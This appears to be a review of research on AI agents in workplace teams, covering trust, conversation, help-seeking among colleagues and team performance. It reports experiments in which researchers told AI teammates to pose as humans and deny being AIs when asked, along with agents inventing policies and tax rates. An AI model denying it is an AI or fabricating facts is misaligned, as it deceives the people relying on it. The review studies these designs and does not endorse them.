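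Generalising from one agent to another is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the agent that drafts Ana's emails invents a refund policy. If the agent that tests Tom's code runs on the same language model, it may invent things too, so Tom has good reason to check its summaries more carefully. But if the email agent got the policy wrong because somebody gave it last year's document, Tom can learn almost nothing about the testing agent from that mistake. He needs to know why the mistake happened to adjust his trust sensibly, and a message like "the AI got it wrong again" doesn't include the cause.

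### Warnings and hearsay

Trust contagion is most useful when it saves teammates from having to discover a problem themselves. If Tom finds that the agent invents tax rates for Canada and posts an example, Maya and Ana can start checking Canadian tax rates that afternoon. Without his message, each of them might have learned about the problem from an angry customer. Because Tom names the task and includes evidence, his warning can help them calibrate their trust without putting them off the agent's test summaries. A message that said only "The agent is useless" might spread just as quickly, but it would discourage them from using the agent for work it does well.

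Contagion goes wrong most easily when people repeat themselves. Suppose Maya repeats her low opinion at two more meetings without having used the agent again. With the same numbers as before, TIP predicts that Ana's trust will fall from 0.55 to 0.48 and then to 0.44, although she has learned nothing new. Counting every report made sense in the drone experiment because teammates could have new experience to report after each session. In an office, three complaints may all come from one bad afternoon. If Tom also passes on what he heard from Maya, Ana may think that two people have tested the agent when only one has.

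Unfounded distrust can also last a long time, because people who stop using an agent no longer see the successes that would change their minds. They may still be repeating the story of a fault after a model update has fixed it. Unfounded trust at least keeps people in contact with the agent's work, but this helps correct their trust only if somebody checks the work. If a respected engineer's praise persuades everyone to skip the check, nobody finds the errors that would show the praise was wrong.

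Talking about an agent doesn't always bring a team to agreement. Guo and colleagues prove that trust in their model settles after repeated interactions, but it can settle at different levels for people who react differently to successes and failures. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee built a simulation that combines each member's experience of an automated system with conversations between members. Their simulated teammates did not end up with similar levels of trust, which they say is consistent with data from real people. Small early differences in the simulation could lead to very different results.

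They had long space missions in mind, and note that earlier researchers, whose studies typically lasted hours or days, assumed that trust would converge. An office team that works with the same agent for a year is closer in duration to a space mission than to those studies. If Tom comes to rely on the agent while Maya comes to distrust it, she may keep redoing work that he considers finished.

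## How does an agent in the conversation change how people talk to each other?

An agent in a group conversation can change the words people use with each other, the subjects they discuss and how much they feel heard. In one experiment, students took up each other's ideas about a third less when an AI was on the team, but a similar experiment at the same university found no such drop. The agent's behavior seems to matter more than the fact that it is an AI. Most of the evidence comes from students and people recruited online who talked for 10 to 40 minutes, so it may not apply to colleagues who already know each other.

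### Measuring who responds to whom

Both experiments used Group Communication Analysis, a method that measures how closely the messages in a conversation resemble each other in meaning. Software compares each message with earlier ones, including the sender's own. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, describe six measures:

- Participation: how much a member contributes, compared with an equal share.
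- Responsivity: how much a member's messages pick up on what others have said.
- Social impact: how much other people's messages pick up on what the member has said.
- Internal cohesion: how closely a member's messages resemble that member's own earlier ones.
- Newness: how much a member adds that nobody has said yet.
- Communication density: how much meaning a member's messages carry for their length.

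Suppose Tom tells the app team that refunds fail when a customer's card has expired. If Ana asks how many customers have expired cards, her responsivity and his social impact both rise because her message is close in meaning to his. If she asks who is coming to lunch, neither score rises. A warm "Good point!" would probably add little, because it repeats almost nothing of what Tom said. The scores therefore measure whether people develop each other's ideas, which isn't quite the same as whether they listen or are kind.

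### A talkative teammate

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon of the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain to a stranded climber as a storm approached. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. The AI, called "Clever Lamarr", ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had instructions to act as a peer and avoid a chatbot's service language.

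According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), a detailed account of the study, the AI sent the largest share of messages in all 16 of its teams. In 14 of them it ranked first or joint first for internal cohesion, which means it kept returning to its own points. It added less new information than the students did, and its messages carried less meaning for their length. The students still took up its ideas about as much as it took up theirs, and its scores for responsivity and social impact did not differ reliably from their own.

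The larger surprise was what happened to the students.

| Average per student | Teams with an AI | All-human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging (feeling valued, accepted and connected) | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Students with an AI also reported lower status, meaning a weaker sense of having an equal voice and equal influence. The difference in status was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the difference in belonging was borderline. The students' own messages were no less new or dense than those in all-human teams, but their teammates built on their ideas less.

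Nixon and her colleagues suggest that an AI can be a "relational displacer", which fills a place in the conversation where one person would otherwise have turned to another. In four tests, they found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team widened after the news about the climber. They concluded that the negative effect appears at once and doesn't build up during the conversation.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an earlier experiment with a very different task, found that teams in which an AI worked one of the controls communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams. Within the teams that had an AI, the AI communicated most. When the task became harder, all-human teams talked slightly more, while teams with an AI talked less.

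### Two students or three?

The main weakness of Nixon's experiment is that the teams with an AI had two students and the others had three. A pair may talk differently from a group of three whether or not an AI is present. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that averaging per student, as the researchers did, doesn't remove the difference in group size. A student in an all-human team has two classmates whose ideas she can build on and who can build on hers, while a student in a team with an AI has only one.

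Students with an AI had lower participation scores, but this result is hard to interpret. SmarterArticles takes it as a sign that the AI crowded them out. However, the score compares each member's share of the messages with an equal share, so if the AI sends more than a third of the messages, the students' average must fall below an equal share, however much they write.

Choi and her co-authors at the same university had already run an experiment with the same difference in group size. They compared 37 teams of two students and an AI based on GPT-4 with 37 teams of three students. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by their value for surviving a crash landing. Although the researchers had told the AI to keep its replies short, here too it talked a lot and repeated itself. It sent about 40% of its team's messages, and they were roughly three times as long as the students', so it probably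 wrote about two-thirds of the words.

Yet students who worked with an AI averaged slightly higher than students in all-human teams on both responsivity (0.092 against 0.080) and social impact (0.09 against 0.08). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both ran in the opposite direction to Nixon's results. If having one fewer student or a talkative AI on the team were enough to lower these scores, they should have fallen here too. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and either might explain the disagreement. It might also be due to chance, since Nixon's study had only 33 teams.

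Choi and colleagues found that about 12.6% of the words in students' messages were social when they worked with an AI, compared with 9.6% in all-human teams. The AI did much of the planning and often wrote "we", and the researchers think the students took on a more social role in response. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated more than 2,600 pieces of text from about 200 speakers as independent, so one talkative team can have too much influence on the result.

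Both experiments measured what happens when an AI takes a person's place. They didn't include two students working without an AI, which would show how much group size matters, or three students working with one. Testing three students with an AI would be more useful to companies, because an agent usually joins a team without replacing anyone.

### When people don't know who is an AI

People may behave differently simply because they know a teammate is an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) removed this influence in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* by not telling people that an AI might be present. They recruited 905 people online and put them in groups of three, some with one or two AI members. Each group chatted for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking survival items, deciding whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing a film plot.

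The AI members had ordinary first names, made occasional spelling mistakes and denied being AIs if anyone asked. People identified an AI teammate as an AI 31% of the time, and mistook a human teammate for one almost as often, 28% of the time.

Some of the AI members were supportive, praising ideas and inviting people to contribute. Others were contrarian, told to challenge suggestions and be blunt and "mildly dismissive". The researchers limited how often both kinds could post, and their messages were similar in length. The table shows, in standard deviations, how groups of two people and one AI differed from groups of three people.

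| Measure | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | +0.15 (could be chance) | −0.67 |
| Quality of the discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |

Psychological safety is the sense that a person can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished. Participants rated it themselves, and two trained raters judged the discussions without knowing which groups included an AI. The effects remained when Yan and colleagues accounted for how well each person spotted the AI. The statistical model allowed the effects to differ by task, so these figures may not describe all three tasks equally well.

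The groups in the two columns differed in how the AI behaved, and the contrarian AI was rude as well as critical. Group size can't explain the difference in results, because both kinds of group had two people and one AI, and the amount of talking can't easily explain it either. On the survival task, however, people who had talked with a contrarian AI improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups did, by about 0.85 standard deviations. People may therefore learn from an unpleasant teammate while feeling less safe on the team.

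These results are limited evidence about how the humans talked to each other. The questions about psychological safety covered the whole team, so a person could give a low rating because of the AI alone and still feel comfortable with the other human. The raters also judged the whole conversation, including the AI's messages, so a supportive AI that explained its ideas well could raise the score without any change in what the people wrote.

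### Words that outlast the agent

The clearest evidence that an AI affects how people talk to each other comes from their vocabulary. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) tested whether people reuse an AI's words in later conversations with humans, an effect they call spillover.

In the first experiment, 97 people each used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had told the chatbot to be warm and empathetic for half of them, and to be formal and follow company guidelines for the rest. Each person then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

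Anyone who has just answered complaints will use words like "customer" and "response", with or without a chatbot's influence. The researchers therefore compared each person's speech with the set of words their own chatbot had used and the set the other version had used with somebody else. "Sorry", for example, was common in the empathetic version and rare in the formal one. People used an average of 3.00 words per utterance from their own chatbot's set and 2.79 from the other set. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but small, about one extra word in every five utterances. In a further analysis, the estimated increase was 16% (confidence interval about 1% to 36%).

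The second experiment put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four. Each team spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the rules of a treasure-chest puzzle and occasionally heard recorded messages from an AI "Puzzle Master". The messages were helpful or unhelpful, and the voice sounded human or robotic. This AI couldn't listen or answer, so it was much simpler than an agent in a team's chat.

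Riedl and colleagues looked at three effects:

- Vocabulary: After the AI named an important part of the puzzle, the share of mentions that used its name for that part rose by 6 percentage points. The rise was 15 points when the AI was helpful and sounded human.
- Attention: Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned (the regression coefficient was 0.35, p < 0.001).
- Cohesion: The researchers counted pronouns, since people in close-knit groups tend to say "we". "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with a helpful, human-sounding AI, but teams with an unhelpful, human-sounding AI rarely used it. Teams with an unhelpful robotic AI seemed the most cohesive by the researchers' reading of the pronouns, perhaps because members united against it.

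The results for vocabulary and attention are fairly convincing, because the researchers compared the parts of the puzzle that the AI had just mentioned with those it hadn't. They are also unsurprising, since a team that has just received a hint has good reason to discuss it. The result for cohesion is much weaker, because only five teams worked with each version of the AI, and one team that happened to say "we" a lot could have produced the pattern.

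Every team heard an AI, so the experiment can't show how cohesive the teams would have been without one. It does show that an AI can influence a conversation without being accepted as a colleague, because 77% of participants did not regard it as part of the team. Riedl and colleagues think a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects, but that a company could check every word of the sheet, which it can't do with everything an AI will write.

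When people in an office adopt an agent's wording, they can also adopt a judgment it implies. If an agent keeps calling a problem "the refund delay", Maya and Tom may start calling it that too, although Tom would have called it a fault. "Delay" suggests that customers only have to wait, and Ana may then tell them so.

### Five weeks with the same agent

Each of these experiments measured a single session. For *Out of sync*, Nixon and three colleagues followed 48 students in 17 teams over five weeks. Each team chatted for about ten minutes a week with an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers limited to about 30% of the turns.

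Nine teams had a challenging agent that asked "what if" questions when they agreed too quickly and mentioned people they had forgotten to consider. It was much more polite than the contrarian AI in Yan's experiment. The other eight teams had a supportive agent that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions, but was not allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas.

Students rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session, by a large margin (1.57 standard deviations), and one called it an "annoying cheerleader". But when they rated how well their own team had combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements, teams with the supportive agent began below the others and, over the weeks, rose above them. These teams also used more positive words over time in their spoken reflections after each session, eventually overtaking the other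 teams.

The challenging agent appeared better for collaboration in the first session but worse in the last, so looking at either session alone would have been misleading. Asking students which agent was helpful would also have missed the change, because their answer would have been the same every week. Nixon found that the negative social effect appears immediately, but that finding covers only 18 minutes and doesn't show whether the effect is still there a month later.

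The improvement may not have come from the supportive agent's support. Its teams may have grown closer by putting up with an agent they found useless, much as some teams seemed to unite against Riedl's robotic voice. The teams that rated their agent less helpful did tend to improve more (r = 0.64). The researchers also loosened both agents' roles after the first session, which may have helped the supportive agent more because it had been allowed to contribute so little. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than none.

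### The AI, the talking or the place it takes

An agent could affect a conversation because people respond differently to an AI, because it talks too much, or because it takes a place in the group that a person could have filled. Some experiments are relevant to each explanation, but none separates all three.

A contrarian AI lowered psychological safety in Yan's experiment even though people mostly failed to recognise it as an AI, so knowing that a teammate is an AI is probably not the main reason people talk differently. It may still make a difference. In the five-week study, students' replies to the agent contained less agreement and social language than their replies to each other. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people gave AI partners instructions, but with human partners they also negotiated and made small talk. A group that spends a third of its time addressing an agent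 may therefore have a more businesslike conversation overall, even if people are as friendly to each other as before.

The best evidence that an AI does harm by talking too much comes from Nixon's 16 teams with an AI. The larger the AI's share of the conversation, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52). With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. Causation could also run the other way, because if two students don't get on and write little, the AI's share rises even if it says no more than usual. Graffius notes that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked. But the GPT-4 agent in Choi's experiment dominated the conversation without making students less responsive, and students in the five-week study found their agent more helpful in sessions where it said more. An agent's long messages may be a problem mainly when they contain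 little that is new.

If people respond to each other less because the agent takes up a place, even a quiet and pleasant agent should have this effect. Yan's supportive AI took a person's place without a measurable loss of psychological safety, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But Yan didn't measure how much the humans responded to each other, which fell in Nixon's teams.

A better experiment would keep three people in every team and count only their replies to each other. Some teams would have no agent, some a quiet one and some a talkative one. In a fourth set, a person would post the talkative agent's messages under their own name. If replies fell even with the quiet agent, its presence would be the likely cause. If they fell only with the talkative agent, and not when a person posted the same messages, both the amount of talk and the fact that it came from an AI would matter.

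For now, the evidence that the agent's manner changes how people talk to each other is stronger than the evidence for any of the three explanations, because Yan and colleagues varied the agent's manner while keeping the number of people and the amount of AI talk about the same.

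## Do colleagues turn to each other less once agents are available?

People seem to take fewer routine questions to colleagues once they can ask an AI, but it is less clear whether they interact less overall. In a large randomised trial of a workplace assistant, people spent less time on email but replied to about as many email threads as before and spent about as long in meetings. Nearly all the evidence concerns assistants that one person uses alone. For agents present in a group, the main evidence is the interviews at Google, where some people moved conversations to channels the agent couldn't see.

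One expectation is that AI will replace contact between colleagues, because people who can get an answer from it at any hour will ask each other less and gradually lose touch. Another is that AI will filter that contact by taking over the routine questions, which leaves people more time for conversations that need a colleague. People would ask each other fewer questions in either case, so researchers can only tell the two apart by measuring whether the rest of the contact between colleagues shrinks, stays the same or grows.

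### What a small question does

Suppose Ana asks Tom whether the shopping app can refund a purchase made with a gift card. He says it can't, because gift cards go through a different payment company. An AI with access to the code could have told her that faster. But Tom also learns from the question that Ana is about to promise customers something the app can't do. Ana learns a little about how payments work and that Tom is the person to ask. They have also talked, which makes it easier to bring up something awkward next week.

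In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) review research on the "help-seeker's dilemma", in which someone who asks for help may solve the problem but risks looking incompetent and may feel indebted. The helper also loses time. Asking an AI avoids most of these drawbacks, so people may prefer it even when a colleague would have given a better answer.

Whether a question is routine also depends on who asks it. A new colleague may learn the job by asking questions that a senior engineer has answered fifty times. Filtering out such questions could therefore suit experienced staff while removing much of the contact through which juniors learn.

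### A model of software teams

In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 152 software professionals. They started from the theory that a team works well when its members know who knows what, and that people keep this knowledge up to date by consulting each other. They asked participants how they worked with AI, how often they dealt with colleagues, and whether their teams had problems such as information staying within one subgroup. They analysed the responses with structural equation modelling, which combines answers to related questions into scores and estimates how strongly those scores are associated.

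People who coordinated their work more closely with AI did not report coordinating with colleagues significantly more or less often (the coefficient was −0.12 in one model and 0.04 in another). They did report less fragmented communication. Someone one standard deviation higher on coordination with AI tended to be about 0.4 standard deviations lower on fragmentation (coefficient −0.41). One respondent's comment fits the filtering view. AI dealt with the general questions, the respondent said, so the ones that reached colleagues were more specific.

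The survey also asked whether people knew which tasks to give an AI and where their own expertise exceeded the tool's. Those who said they did shared knowledge with colleagues somewhat more often (about 0.25). This result is less reliable because answers to the three questions about sharing knowledge were not very consistent.

AI may still affect coordination, even though the survey found no significant link. The margin of error around −0.12 runs from about −0.42 to 0.19, so a substantial fall is possible. Nearly all the respondents used AI at least about half the time, so the survey compared people who worked with AI more and less closely, and it provides little evidence about people who don't use it.

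A survey like this can't show what causes what. A team that writes down its decisions will probably have less fragmented communication and also get more out of AI, because the AI has better notes to work from. The two would then be correlated even if AI did nothing for communication. Annunziata and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and the possibility that healthy teams take up AI more readily. Each person also answered all the questions at the same time, so someone in a good mood may have rated both the AI and the team favourably.

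Some respondents described AI replacing help from colleagues. One wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate", and another that AI had reduced the need to ask for help with bugs. The researchers treat these as minority experiences that the overall pattern doesn't confirm. But these respondents described a change over time, which a single survey can't measure, so the change may be real even if the correlations are correct.

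### Email and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, which gives much better evidence about cause. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, used software records of what people did over about six months but did not see the content of their work.

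The table shows both the effect of having access to Copilot, whether or not people used it, and the estimated effect of using it in at least half the weeks.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email threads replied to each week | 13.6 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Hours a week in video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
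| Hours until a document with co-authors was finished | 288 | −42 | −73 |

People got through their email faster and replied to about as many conversations, but they read slightly less of what others wrote. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that people with Copilot read nine fewer emails a week. Managers saved time mainly by reading fewer emails, and other staff by spending less time on each. A manager who reads only a summary will probably learn what a team decided but may miss that two of its members are annoyed with each other.

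Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of email-free time, in blocks of at least half an hour. They did not spend more time in video meetings, so there is no sign that they used the time to talk to colleagues, although they may have done so in person.

Dillon and colleagues think meetings stayed the same because people can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were similar for people with more such colleagues, but on average only 37% of that group's close colleagues had it. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole team has assistants. Its main results also leave out chat messages, which people often use for quick questions, and the Copilot of 2023 was far less capable than current agents.

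### Fewer collaborators, longer discussions

Studies of open-source software, which anyone can help to write, found larger changes. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant and not the product used in the email trial. GitHub, a site where developers share code, used an internal ranking to decide which developers got the assistant free. Developers just above and just below the cut-off were much alike, so comparing them is almost as good as a randomised trial.

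*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, summarises results for 187,489 developers between July 2022 and July 2024. When developers had free access to AI, their number of collaborators fell by 79%, and they worked on 15 more projects. Coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of their work, and project management fell by 10 points.

This is the strongest evidence for replacement, but it may not apply to offices. Open-source developers are often volunteers who can choose their projects, while an office worker can't drop most of her colleagues. The developers also spent more time on unfamiliar projects, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond Productivity*. Someone who tries many new projects alone will have fewer collaborators on a typical project, even if she talks to her previous collaborators as much as before.

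Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, followed whole projects in 2021 and 2022 and found that when a project's developers used GitHub Copilot, more people discussed the code and each of them said more. Code contributions rose by 5.9%, but the time needed to agree on contributions and add them to the project rose by 8%. Developers chose whether to use Copilot, so this study is weaker evidence of cause than the one based on GitHub's ranking.

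Both results can be true, because each developer may need fewer people to write code while the project receives more code that somebody has to discuss. Coordination time rose most for code from occasional contributors, who know the project less well. Much of the extra talk may therefore have been about whether to accept somebody's code rather than about helping a colleague who was stuck.

### Mentoring at Anthropic

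In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about their use of Claude as a personal assistant. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that many now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. About half said the way their team worked together hadn't changed, while others had less contact with colleagues.

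The share of questions that go to an agent can overstate the drop in questions to colleagues, because people may also ask more questions overall. One employee said that 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude, but the same person also asked far more questions than before. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 40 in total, 85% of them to Claude. She still asks colleagues six questions a week, 40% fewer than before.

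Another employee relied on the team 80% less but said the remaining 20% was "crucial", which matches how supporters describe filtering. The effects on mentoring were more mixed. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Other engineers doubted that people learn as much from Claude's answers, because someone who struggles with a bug also learns how the rest of the system works.

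Mentoring may also survive through reviews. A developer in Annunziata's survey said that AI made it easier to divide work among juniors, but that seniors still reviewed everything the juniors did. Juniors learn something from a review, but only after they have made their choices. The senior also has to notice a misunderstanding that the junior might have revealed by asking.

Anthropic sells Claude, and the employees knew that their answers weren't anonymous. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to take part. Still, the company published several comments that don't flatter its product. They show how colleagues can come to turn to each other less, but not how common this is.

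Surveys by software vendors, such as one from July 2026 on workers who ask AI before their managers, are weaker evidence. The vendor benefits if asking an AI looks normal, and it chooses the questions and which results to publicise. Workers who ask an AI first may still go to their manager afterwards with a better question. Without data from earlier years, such a survey also can't show that managers are asked fewer questions than before, because the workers might previously have searched the web.

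### Does it matter whether colleagues can see the AI?

Chow and colleagues ran an experiment on what makes people less willing to ask colleagues for feedback. They recruited 248 US office workers who used AI at least a few times a week and didn't distrust it. Each read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation, eight with an AI assistant and two without, and rated on a five-point scale how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

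| Task | Change in willingness to seek help when using AI |
|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on a draft | −0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about one's view | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Finding information | −0.12 (could be chance) |

With AI available, people's inclination to ask colleagues fell most for coming up with ideas, where a colleague might contribute something an AI wouldn't. One participant expected better ideas from the AI than from co-workers. Under the filtering view, the largest fall would be for finding information, the most routine of these tasks. But people without AI were already least inclined to ask colleagues for information, so there was less room for a fall.

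Willingness to seek help was 0.31 points higher when colleagues could see the conversation with the AI than when the person used the AI privately. It did not differ significantly according to whether the AI helped with the task or did it all, or whether the AI had access to company documents. Judging from the figures, willingness was about 0.4 points lower with a private AI than with no AI, but only about 0.1 points lower with a visible one. Participants explained that colleagues who could see the conversation would already know the background and see that the participants had tried to solve the problem themselves.

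The paper concludes that junior staff's relationships are more vulnerable than managers', but the evidence for this is weak. In the scenarios with AI, juniors were less willing than managers to seek help. The researchers did not report whether the same gap existed without AI, and only 21 participants were managers. The experiment also measured what people said they would do with an imaginary colleague. An intention to ask colleagues for help less often may not last, and Chow and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI more often were lonelier, but also wanted company more and helped colleagues more.

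### When the agent is in the channel

In the visible scenarios, colleagues could see one person's exchange with an AI. Google's Team Agent could also read what colleagues wrote to each other, and it sometimes brought them together. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had missed. The lead then approved the document. One user was also glad when it suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting. But it also proposed meetings to people who were happy arguing in the chat, and they had to decline meetings with each other that they hadn't wanted.

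Other users took conversations elsewhere because they felt watched. One moved discussions about hiring to a channel without the agent. Another had tried for years to keep the team's chat candid and felt that the agent undermined this. A third thought their team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived. These people still wanted to talk to each other, but not in front of the agent, whereas people in the studies of personal assistants asked an AI instead of a colleague.

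Users had practical reasons for concern as well as a general unease. One person told teammates that a poster was going well, and the agent promptly posted a link to the unfinished draft, which the person hadn't wanted anyone to see. When one agent served several channels, users worried that it might repeat something from a group of 20 people in a group of 1,500. The developers had separated private conversations with the agent from the group chat, but this meant the agent couldn't use background given in confidence the way a good program manager would.

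Qadri and colleagues did not compare how many messages people sent each other before and after the agent arrived, so the team that seemed to use its chat less may have been talking just as much somewhere else. But moving to private channels can leave out colleagues as well as the agent. If Maya and Tom discuss a delay in a private chat to keep it from the agent, Ana won't see the discussion either.

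## Do teams with an AI agent perform better?

Whether a team performs better with an AI depends on the comparison. In a large experiment at Procter & Gamble, one person with an AI did about as well as two people without one, but giving a pair an AI made no reliable difference to the average result. In experiments where an AI replaced a person, teams mostly produced less, even when the AI was better at the job than the person.

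### Three different comparisons

Suppose the company behind the shopping app wants to know whether an agent would help Maya, Tom and Ana. That could mean any of three questions:

- Adding an agent: do the three of them do better with an agent than without one?
- Replacing a person: do Maya, Ana and an agent do better than Maya, Ana and Tom?
- One person with an agent against a team: does Maya with an agent do as well as all three people together?

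An agent may help a person working alone more than it helps a team. It might let Maya write a good announcement by herself because it knows things that Tom and Ana would otherwise have told her. For the same reason, it might add little when Tom and Ana are there.

With two-person teams, the last two comparisons both compare one person and an AI with two people, but the AI's role differs. An AI that replaces a teammate takes over part of the work, while a person who works alone with an AI does the whole job and uses the AI for help.

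Output per person can also rise while the team's output falls. If a team of two people writes eight reports and a team of one person and an agent writes five, the second team produces three fewer reports but one more per person.

### One person with AI at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested the effect of adding an AI and also compared one person using AI with a team. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, each spent a day in an online workshop developing ideas for their own part of the business, such as new baby care products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, who worked together over a video call.

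The AI was a chatbot built on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshop. It answered people's prompts and had no tasks of its own, so it wasn't an AI agent. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had come about. The table gives quality and positive emotions in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top 10% | Positive emotions |
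|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, which is the most important result for a company that wants good proposals from fewer people. People working alone scored higher with AI than without it, by about 10% of the average score.

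Adding AI to a pair of people raised quality by only 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The true effect could be anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.4. The researchers suggest that around 60% of the benefit to people working alone came from the AI doing what a colleague would otherwise have done. This estimate is rough because it depends on the uncertain figure for pairs.

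Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top proposals, and the researchers think combining teamwork with AI may be especially good for producing exceptional ideas. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because pairs with AI did reliably better only than individuals without AI. Their advantage over individuals with AI was borderline (p = 0.06), and their advantage over pairs without AI was not statistically reliable (p = 0.19).

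The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so the experts might have rewarded length. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not get better scores, but probably few of those were as long as the AI-assisted ones. Better evidence comes from an earlier stage of the workshop, when everyone listed five ideas before choosing one to develop. The people with AI already had better ideas.

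However, people with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with 37% for people with AI. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's tendency to agree may have made people less critical. The AI users still produced better proposals because they had better ideas to choose from.

### Technical people with commercial ideas

Among people who worked alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose ideas about the market. This difference disappeared among people who used AI.

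Pairs showed a similar but smaller change. Without AI, their proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, perhaps because one partner's view prevailed. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that pairs without AI also produced balanced proposals, which is hard to reconcile with the two clusters. The experts rated technical and commercial proposals about equally, so balance did not affect quality.

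The AI seems to have helped most where adding a colleague made little difference. Among people who didn't normally develop products, working in a pair without AI raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations over working alone without it, while working alone with AI raised it by 0.32. Two people who are new to a job may have little to teach each other. These groups were fairly small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

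People with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task, and less anxiety and frustration. But the employees had signed up partly to learn about AI, so some of those who worked without it may have been disappointed. One day also can't show how people feel after the novelty wears off. Most of the pairs were strangers. Colleagues who have worked together for years may gain more from each other, or less from a chatbot.

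### An agent in place of a partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral tested an agent that did part of the work itself. They recruited 2,234 people online and randomly assigned each a human partner or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could send messages, rewrite the text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an ad. Ju and Aral told it to pose as a human, but very few people believed it was one.

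The teams made 11,024 ads. A pair of people submitted 7.6 ads on average, while a person with an agent submitted 5.8, so replacing a person with the agent cut the team's output by about a quarter. The researchers emphasise output per person, which was 50% higher for people who worked with the agent than for people with a human partner.

Even the 50% gain may not be due to the agent, because nobody in the experiment worked alone. A person working alone might make well over half as many ads as a pair, since she doesn't have to discuss each one. If she could make 5.8 ads, the agent didn't increase the number. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each ad before submitting it, which may have slowed them down. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they can't measure what the agent contributed without a group of people working alone.

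About 1,200 other people rated the ads on seven-point scales. They rated the text 0.33 points higher in ads made with the agent, but the images 0.13 points lower. People were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad.

The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which displayed them nearly five million times. The two kinds of ad did not differ reliably in click rate or cost per click. Ads with better text got more clicks, and ads with better images cost less per click, so the agent's strength and weakness may have cancelled out. The ads received only 7,546 clicks, fewer than four per ad, so the test could have missed a small difference.

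The agent also changed how people worked. People paired with an agent sent 62% more messages than people in human pairs, and a larger share of their messages concerned the task. They made 62% fewer edits to the text by hand and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. Ju and Aral call this delegation because people directed the agent more than they worked alongside it.

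Their ads were also more alike than those of human pairs, and people who delegated more produced more similar ads. This may not bother a company that needs one good ad, but it would matter more to one that wants to try ten different approaches and keep the one that works.

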